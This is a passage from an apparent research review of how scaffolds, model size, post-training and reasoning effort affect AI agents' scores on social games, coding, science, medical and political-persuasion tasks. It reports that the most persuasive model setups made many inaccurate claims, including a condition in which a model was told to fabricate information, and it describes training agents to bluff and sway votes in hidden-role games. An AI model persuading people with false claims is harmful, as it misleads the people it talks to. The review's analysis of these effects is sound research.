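Memory and the graph seem to have helped two of the three models (middle column). The tone step (last column) shouldn't affect the score, because the test scores an agent's private analysis and the tone step comes after it. Yet GPT-5-mini's score rose by 0.14 when the developers added that step. If chance can produce a change that large, it can also explain the gains from memory and the graph.

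The contest result is hard to interpret. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own analysis, found that invalid moves decided many games of Secret Mafia. Two invalid moves in a row counted as a forfeit, and the games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal eight to twelve. In the division for small models, the top agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mostly reflect surviving other agents' errors. They suggest interpreting any ranking this way when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point.

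Results from other entrants provide some evidence that modules like Revac's can hurt performance. One team added a layer for memory and deduction to a model that had not been trained to use it, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model, the same design reached a 45% win rate.

### The agent's competence and the model's

These results can be read as evidence of real social competence, because the complete agent's abilities are what matter in practice. GRAIL supports this reading best, since it beat people who were trying to deceive it, but its competence is narrow. Its tracker needs a fixed number of evil players and thousands of recorded games with the same rules, and a salary negotiation or a political argument has neither. GRAIL also can't play the evil side. For Revac, it is uncertain whether even the complete agent is socially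 competent, because the contest rewarded valid moves so heavily.

The opposite view is that such scores reveal little about the underlying model, and the evidence on win rates strongly supports it. GRAIL won 75% of its games with an 8-billion-parameter model while ignoring that model's opinions about the other players. When Rahimirad and colleagues let models play without the tracker, the smaller versions of R1 did much worse than the full one. A tracker can therefore hide large differences between models. The researchers also set β lower for small models, so the models that read people worst had the least influence on the agent's beliefs.

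The same study shows that researchers can still learn about the model inside a scaffolded agent if they score the model's part separately. Rahimirad and colleagues compared the models' judgements of the chat with the players' true roles, using a score (F1) that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed evil players and false suspicions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.47, the 70-billion one 0.60 and the 405-billion one 0.73. The researchers also counted messages that misstated the events of the game, such as blaming a player for a quest they hadn't joined. The smallest model did this in 25% of its messages and the largest in 9%, even though both had the tracker's beliefs in their prompts.

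## Whole scaffolds compared across many models

The largest experiments that combine many models with many complete scaffolds use tasks from coding, web research, science and medicine, and hardly any of these tasks depend on understanding or persuading people. The results therefore can't serve as estimates for agents that negotiate or bluff, but they help explain when a scaffold changes scores a lot and when it barely matters.

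### What the loop decides

Wang and colleagues, whose study of medical agents supplied the variance formula, describe a scaffold as three procedures. One builds the model's input text, another carries out the model's action and records the result, and a third determines when to stop. Each can change a score without any change to the model.

Tool formats are one example. A tool is an operation that the scaffold offers, such as opening a file, and the model has to call it by the right name. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 everyday work tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 in Goose. In Goose, models are meant to read text files through the command line, but Qwen kept calling "read" or "read_file", which Goose doesn't have. Other models switched to the command line. Qwen made these calls on only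 33 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. On some other tasks in Goose, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never turned them into finished work.

The scaffold also affects what happens after an error. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of four scaffolds and five models on three sets of computer tasks. A close reading of 192 failures found that the model started the response in 180. But a model can only respond to a failure that the scaffold reports to it. The PI scaffold sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a final command that never returned. The OpenHands scaffold ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had kept sending an incomplete edit command.

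Context trimming matters once a task outgrows the model's context window. Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold with parts they could switch off. When they switched off the summaries of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of room in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its average score on those tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05. Trimming can also remove too much. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, and in 38 of them the scaffold replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them.

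A scaffold's stopping rules can end a run too early. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On one large set of tasks, 34 of OpenCode's runs with Qwen3.8-27B ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed.

### The case for the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They limit the claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. They reason that a model receives only the information the scaffold gives it, and that over many steps an agent's success depends on how quickly errors get back to the model and how much relevant information stays in its context. A better model makes fewer errors, but it can't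 fix a scaffold that doesn't report them.

Part of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% in that scaffold to 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain about twice the spread between the six models. This comparison makes the scaffold look more important relative to the model, because the six leading models leave out most of the variation between models. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that public results can't show which part of a scaffold made the difference.

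They therefore ran a factorial experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software bugs. One scaffold was deliberately bare, with no context trimming and no retries. The second added both, and the third also checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Bare | With trimming and retries | With self-checks as well |
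|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. By the variance formula, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance in the nine averages, the model for 3%, and interaction plus noise for 9%.

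The scaffold effect is real, but the experiment's design makes it look large next to the model effect. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar leaderboard rankings and three scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. A different selection could have made the model effect the larger one.

They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. They treat this as evidence that model and scaffold interact, but the reversals could easily be due to chance. Liu and Han found that rerunning an agent changed the outcome of 6% to 8% of tasks on most of the same benchmark with one model, and about 13% of its hardest tasks across models. If rerunning changes 10% of outcomes here, the difference between two cells of the table has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Eight of the nine gaps between models in the same scaffold are 3 points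 or less.

### Good scaffolds against other good scaffolds

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether well-known commercial scaffolds beat its own. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe asks for advice, then generates several possible actions and carries out only the one it rates highest.

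METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. It compared the results with a bootstrap, which resamples them at random many times and recalculates both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Triframe, METR's own scaffold, did better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

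The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because their developers built them for a person who checks in on the work, and METR's tasks involve no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR's early measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to work better for its model. The token limit probably didn't hold Claude Code back, since raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate.

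METR's result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' experiment. METR compared working scaffolds with one another, not with a deliberately bare one, and it didn't compare the size of the scaffold effect with that of a model effect. The result suggests that once a scaffold handles the basics, further engineering may add little on tasks like these.

Liu and Han reached a similar conclusion with more models, and also measured how much results vary when the same agent is rerun. On 45 hard tasks, rerunning an identical agent changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and a minimal scaffold with a single tool differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

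The pairing of model and scaffold still mattered. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but it beat the minimal scaffold by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The same study also shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second the minimal scaffold scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant, so the second run alone would have suggested a real difference between the two scaffolds.

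The choice of scaffold can also affect token use much more than the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Vats and Golev took the token counts from the scaffolds' own reports, and Goose reports only a total. With one of the models, that total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that resends its instructions and history each turn. Yao and colleagues counted the tokens in each call to the model and found that OpenCode used 2.3 times as many as Goose with GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly fewer with GLM-5.3. Liu and Han found cost differences between scaffolds ranging from under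 10% to about fourfold, depending on the model.

### A 28-point gap on web research

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was a basic ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools.

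On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the basic loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude attempts affected by a software fault at the provider, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls from 28 points to 14.

The gap may have more to do with tools than with planning. Starace reports that, by an oversight, the basic loop had a web browser instead of the planning scaffolds' search tool and lacked their text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and for Opus their estimated advantages over the basic loop were nearly equal (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds). So there is little sign that the structure of the plan mattered for Opus, and the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of the tools.

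Structure did matter for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. On the easier questions it scored only 23% when it had to write a full plan first, clearly lower than with either of the other scaffolds. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, so a planning scaffold may have supplied reasoning that the models would normally do themselves, as NegoMate's preparation notes did for GPT-4o-mini.

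### Variance shares in science and medicine

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 attempts at tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule or simulating a material, across eight scientific areas. The AI model's reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained. The area and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

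The study used only two scaffolds. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as ordinary text, and in the other it used the provider's structured format for calling tools. Neither added memory, planning or checks. The three models, by contrast, ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1.5% therefore shows that the format of tool calls made little difference, but it is much weaker evidence about scaffolds in general.

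The researchers also conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning, which ignored evidence in 68% of the runs they analysed. They base this on a second experiment, in which they gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on routine workflows, but on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This is good evidence that a head start doesn't teach a model to reason, but the researchers didn't test a belief tracker, which works differently because it updates beliefs in place of the model.

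Wang and colleagues tested scaffolds that differ much more, running five open-weight models in five complete products, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The scaffold's share was largest when agents had to find facts in long patient histories, at 25%, or 40% including its interaction with the model. On long clinical workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

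Wang and colleagues' most useful result for other fields is that much of the scaffold effect came from whether agents gave a usable answer at all. On the two kinds of task that required an answer, they compared how often agents gave a usable answer with how good the answers were on questions that every scaffold had answered. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on those shared questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, while the rate of usable answers differed by as much as 0.54.

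### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

Yao and colleagues tested ten models on seven scaffolds and found that the scores of models with higher averages varied less across scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). Epoch AI, a research group, also says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. It cites differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

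One model, Qwen3.8-27B, contributes a lot to the pattern in *Harness-Bench*. Its scores ranged over 39 points across the seven scaffolds, compared with 5 to 9.5 for each other model. But Qwen did badly in only two scaffolds, and its scores in the other five ranged over 7 points. Without Qwen, the correlation is still −0.67. The pattern also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and its scores varied little, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% to 32%.

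Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, seem to have found the opposite with twelve video games. They gave two models a step for reflecting on past moves, a step for planning, both, or neither, and ranked the results within each game. GPT-4o's average rank improved from 3.3 with neither step to 2.2 with both (lower is better). Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, showed no consistent improvement and scored zero in five of the games whichever steps the researchers added. They suggest the extra steps made the prompts too complicated for it.

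Even GPT-4o didn't always benefit from more scaffolding. In *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game about finding contradictions in testimony, reflection raised its score from 50 to 85, but adding planning lowered it to 53.

The two findings can both be true because they are about different things. *Harness-Bench* measured how much a score varies between scaffolds, and a weak model's score can vary widely because one scaffold causes it to make errors. *Orak* measured whether extra parts help. To benefit from a reflection step, a model has to identify its own mistakes and act on them, and a very weak model may do neither.

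The scaffold's effect also depends on the difficulty of the task. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, excluding attempts that hit the fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

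Li and colleagues' scores show a similar change with newer models. On a set of general computer tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score varied by 11 points across four scaffolds and Claude Opus 5's by 7. On much harder command-line tasks, Claude's score varied by 27 points and DeepSeek's by only 6, because DeepSeek failed nearly all of those tasks in every scaffold.

This suggests that a scaffold matters most when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. A model can do easy tasks in any reasonable scaffold, and no ordinary scaffold is enough for tasks that are far too hard for it. As models improve, they should need less help with today's tasks, but scaffolds may matter in the same way on harder ones. The non-reasoning models that lost points with the more demanding Hanabi scaffold also fit this account, because that scaffold required probability calculations they couldn't handle.

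### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group chose to compare:

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of similar ability | From bare to elaborate | Scaffold mattered much more |
| METR | Two, each tested separately | Simple or general designs against commercial products | No clear difference between scaffolds |
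| Starace | Five, from small to leading | Basic loop and two planning designs, with different tools | Scaffold moved one model by up to 28 points |
| Vats and Golev | Two of similar ability | Three complete products | Small effects of both on success |
| Liu and Han | Seven, from small to leading | Three complete products | Model mattered more, apart from some pairings |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three, about a year apart | Two formats for the same loop | Model mattered much more |
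| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Five complete products | Model mattered more |

Li and colleagues' results on the hard command-line tasks show that the variance shares can change a lot with the choice of models, even within a single study. Across all five models, the variance formula gives 88% for the model, 2% for the scaffold and 10% for interaction plus noise. With only the three strongest (Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3), the shares become 48%, 11% and 41%. In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 of the 63 tasks and GPT solved 31, but in PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The better choice between these two models therefore depends on the scaffold, even though the average scaffold effect is small.

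A limit on time or steps can lower a slower scaffold's score. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, and 10 of OpenCode's 50 runs with one model failed because they ran out of time. Wang and colleagues allowed an hour, but one scaffold still reached the limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations with one model. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do should raise the limit until the score stops rising, as METR did for Claude Code. An evaluator testing a product with a fixed response time should keep the tight limit.

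The model usually matters more than the scaffold when the models compared differ greatly in ability. When leading models have similar ability, a poor scaffold or a bad pairing of model and scaffold can easily outweigh the difference between them, though the average difference between two competent scaffolds is often small. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of either side's best paper suggests.

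### What should carry over to social tasks

The dependence on pairings should carry over to social games, since it already appears in the Hanabi and Werewolf experiments. Failures of format, retries and stopping should carry over too, because they have little to do with the task's subject, and they decided many of the Secret Mafia games in the MindGames contest. Wang and colleagues' method of separating usable answers from good ones would help. An evaluator could report how often an agent makes a valid move, and then its win rate in games without a forfeit. Reruns are probably even more important in social games, where the cards, roles and other players all add luck.

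The benefit of self-checks and retries needs testing in social tasks. A coding agent can run its program, read the error and try again on the same file, but a negotiator can't take back an insulting offer and may not learn from a refusal what was wrong with the offer. Li and colleagues found that agents repaired errors well when they got a clear signal, but that their final checks against their own criteria often missed real mistakes. In a social task, an agent may have only its own criteria to check against until the game is over.

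METR's near-tie may not apply to social skill either. A coding scaffold gives the model tools and keeps it focused on the task, but usually leaves the main reasoning to the model. A belief tracker such as GRAIL does part of the social reasoning, and GRAIL clearly beat an earlier scaffold that used the same model. So the scaffold's share of measured skill could be larger in games with fixed rules than in coding, and much smaller in open conversation, where such a tracker has few fixed rules to use.

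Zhang and colleagues' claim doesn't cover short persuasion tasks. If an agent writes a single message, the loop has no errors to catch and no history to trim, so most of the scaffold's influence has to come from instructions and facts about the reader. Evaluators could check this by giving several models the same facts, with and without a draft-and-revise step, and comparing how much each version changes people's opinions.

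## The model's own share: size, reasoning and training

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come close to this test, and they also separate the effects of the model's own components. "The model" is a single term in the variance formula, but it combines the amount of pretraining, the post-training and, for reasoning models, how long the model works before it answers. Each can change a score while the scaffold stays the same.

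### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model for two to ten turns. The effects below are differences in final agreement from the control group, in points on that scale.

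| Change | Part of the agent | Added effect (points) | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | Model | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | Model | +3.50 | 8.6 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 candidate replies, open models | Scaffold | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | Scaffold | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Best of eight prompts instead of a basic one | Scaffold | +2.29 | 8.3 |
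| Information about the participant | Both | +0.43 | 8.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | Scaffold | +2.94 | 6.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models the same post-training, on 100,000 general conversations, to isolate the effect of pretraining. Among these models, using ten times as much computation increased persuasion by 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which differ in size and post-training, they found no reliable effect of size (+0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3, thought to be the largest model in the study, shifted people's views by 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

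The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. They differed by 3.50 points in a direct comparison within one experiment, slightly more than the 3.19 points that the researchers' fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

With a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, the effect was 8.34 points. The best prompt, which told the model to argue with facts and evidence, raised it to 10.60. Prompts based on two well-known techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic one.

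Information about the participant added little, whether the researchers supplied it in the prompt or used it in training. In the negotiation studies, by contrast, facts the model lacked seemed to matter more than tactical advice. The task probably explains the difference, since an agent can argue for a policy without knowing anything about the listener but can't bargain well for a buyer whose limit it doesn't know.

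### Training that works like a scaffold

Hackenburg and colleagues count choosing among candidate replies as post-training because they trained a second model, called a reward model, to do it. The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model itself didn't change, so if the score is divided between model and scaffold, the gain belongs to the scaffold.

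The reward model produced a large gain for a small model. In the preprint of their paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of Llama-3.1-8B at about 6 points without the reward model and about 9 with it, which at least matches the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, so there was less to choose between.

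The researchers also trained the persuading model itself, by fine-tuning two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which wasn't significant. The researchers conclude that post-training matters more than size. If reply selection counts as scaffold, the evidence for this comes mainly from comparisons between commercial models, especially the two versions of GPT-4o. Those comparisons show that post-training can make a big difference, but not which kind does.

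### Why the figures aren't shares

The size of each effect in the table depends on how big a change the researchers chose to consider, so the table's order, with post-training first and model size near the bottom, is not a ranking of causes. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points, and the models in the study span nearly five such increases, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Grok-3. The total rise over that range is about 7.6 points, a larger effect than any other in the table. Model size therefore explains a lot about why these models differ, even though one more tenfold increase from today's largest models would add little.

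The table also mixes averages with extremes. The figure for computation is an average slope, while the 3.50 points come from one striking pair of models and the 2.29 from the best of eight prompts. The starting levels also differ. Reply selection added 2.32 points to a base of 7.3, a gain of 32%, while the best prompt added its 2.29 points to a higher base, a gain of 27%.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalization and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The gains from these changes do not simply add together, because some of the changes strengthen one another. The March version of GPT-4o had its largest lead over the August version when both used the information prompt, so the new post-training partly improved how the model responds to a particular scaffold.

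### The loss of accuracy

Much of what made the models persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The information prompt lowered accuracy from 78% to 62% for the March GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and reply selection lowered it by 2.2 points for the open models. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive.

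In the most persuasive combination, the model made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts runs short of true ones. A persuasion score alone can hide a change in how the model persuades, so evaluators should report accuracy beside it.

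### Newer models and the same prompt

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the information prompt to newer models. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total, on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Each model argued either with a plain prompt or with the information prompt from the earlier study. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of people who supported its position:

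| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| November 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

The information prompt didn't help on average, but its effect varied widely between models. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. By the variance formula, the model accounts for 46% of the variance among the eight November effects, the prompt for 4%, and interaction plus noise for the remaining 50%.

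Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt hurts GPT and helps Claude and Grok, but their evidence for the harm is much stronger. The losses for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were larger than the gains for Claude and Grok, and they appeared in two separate samples. In the first experiment, the gains were below one point, with a standard error of about 1.6, and the estimates in the second experiment are even less precise.

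The reason for the losses is less certain. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition. Opinions changed more in conversations with such suggestions, but citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes. However, a model may suggest a petition because the other person already seems convinced, so the suggestions could be a result of persuasion instead of a cause. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their analysis.

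A second follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had done about eight hours of paid research. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The next experiment changed the scaffold by limiting some of the AI's messages to the debaters' length and speed, about 51 words every 92 seconds. Without the limit, the AI had averaged 294 words per message and answered almost at once.

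The limit on message length and timing reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. This limit is part of the scaffold, so a simple scaffold change removed that lead. The model provides the ability to produce 300 relevant words in a moment, but the scaffold determines whether it can use that ability.

The limit changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. All the AI persuaders used the information prompt. If that prompt affects GPT-5.4 as it affected GPT-5, the study may have underestimated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be.

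### Reasoning effort

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, so an evaluator can vary the amount like a part of the scaffold. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) varied it for GPT-5.5.

The benchmark has five programming games, including poker and a multiplayer version of Snake, and 75 hidden programs that play them. An agent watches a hidden program play, can write its own opponents to test how the program reacts, and then writes code meant to make the same moves. The score is the average distance between the two programs' moves, where 0 is a perfect copy. The agent has to infer a strategy from behaviour, which is a narrow form of social reading because nobody talks, lies or changes strategy in response.

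| Agent | Snake | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold, low effort | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Codex scaffold, low effort | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Codex scaffold, high effort | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that scaffold and effort matter about equally. The better scaffold improved the average by 0.03, and higher effort improved it by 0.04. But more than half of the gain from effort comes from Halite, where scores are unreliable. When the researchers ran another model five times on the same Halite programs, the set that was hard to copy varied greatly from run to run. Without Halite, the two improvements are nearly equal, at 0.023 and 0.025.

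They also say the two effects add together, but their experiment can't establish this without a result for the minimal scaffold with high effort. A model that reasons for longer might need the better scaffold less, or might make better use of it.

Differences between models were at least as large. In the minimal scaffold, GPT-5 averaged 0.15 and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.23, about the same gap as between the best and worst GPT-5.5 agents. The option to write test opponents improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's average from 0.26 to 0.20 but left GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.23. The stronger models designed opponents that would reveal a particular habit, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that stood still.

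### Training on wins and training on social skills

Post-training can also target social games directly. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on hidden-role games. They first rewarded a model only for winning games in which the other players were fixed language-model agents.

This training was unstable in most of the six games. In Werewolf, the average reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf it ended about where it started.

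The training method helps explain why. It plays a group of comparable games and compares each game's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a game has a positive advantage, training makes the model's choices in that game more likely, and if the advantage is negative, it makes them less likely. When the model loses every game in a group, the rewards are all equal and it learns nothing from that group. With a 10% chance of winning each game and eight games per group (a size chosen for illustration), this would happen 43% of the time. When a group contains a win, every message the model sent in the winning game gets credit, including the bad ones.

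One role, the Assassin in Avalon, did improve steadily when winning was the only reward. The Assassin can turn a defeat into a victory by identifying Merlin at the end, so rewarding wins comes close to rewarding one correct inference. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable answers during the game and saved its effort for that decision.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded the two social skills separately. For social reading, the model named the players it suspected and the software compared its answer with the true roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. The gains were larger later in the game. In Werewolf, the model's score for identifying the werewolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third, which suggests that it learned to combine evidence from several rounds.

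The test of social influence measured the effect of a single message. The other agents voted on a proposed Avalon team, read the trained model's message and voted again. Training made the vote more likely to go in the model's favor for all five models, by 11% to 21%. Results varied more on a harder task, in which a player on the werewolves' side had to turn votes against someone else. DeepSeek-7B improved by 29% and Qwen3-4B by only 2%.

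The researchers combined these rewards and trained every player on the good side at once. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version, and from near zero to about 70% in Avalon.

These are large gains, but they don't prove that rewarding social skills works better than rewarding wins. The win-only experiments trained one player, while the combined ones trained a whole team, and a team has far more control over the result. Zhang and colleagues say that rewarding wins was also unstable in preliminary tests of the team version, but they don't show those runs. The combined reward also included points for events such as voting out a werewolf. These points reward smaller steps towards winning, and they may be the main reason the training worked.

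### What fixed opponents leave out

The opponents in all these experiments were fixed agents that never learned from their defeats. Zhang and colleagues call them "pretrained" because they had no training on these games. A model can win nearly every game against such opponents by exploiting a habit they can't change, and its training curve would look the same as if it had learned to read people well.

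The researchers played the trained nine-player team against nine other models, with 100 games each. The team won between 72% and 96% of the games against each model, so it hadn't merely learned to beat one opponent. But seven of the nine were Qwen models, and the team's lowest win rate was against Kimi K2.5, one of the other two. All nine were also fixed, and opponents that trained alongside the team might have learned to exploit its habits.

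The measure of influence has a related weakness. In the full games, it counts how often other players vote the way the agent intended. Most of those players were copies of the same trained model, which may agree because they reason similarly. Such agreement is useful for coordination, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could persuade players that aren't copies of it.

Evaluators who didn't know which team was trained reviewed complete games and rated the trained team's overall play 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 before training. The rating for human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, which wasn't significant. The paper describes the evaluators as invited people, but one of its checks excludes games in which the opponent was the same model as "the scalable evaluator", so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings. The evaluators didn't play against the team, so the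 ratings don't measure how well it would play against people.

### A boundary that moves

Developers can train a model to do what a scaffold used to supply. The best-known case is step-by-step reasoning, which once needed a prompt. The same could happen to reply selection. A developer could use a reward model to pick the most persuasive of 12 replies, then train the persuading model to write replies like the ones picked. If the training succeeded, the agent would behave as it did before, but the gain would now count as the model's.

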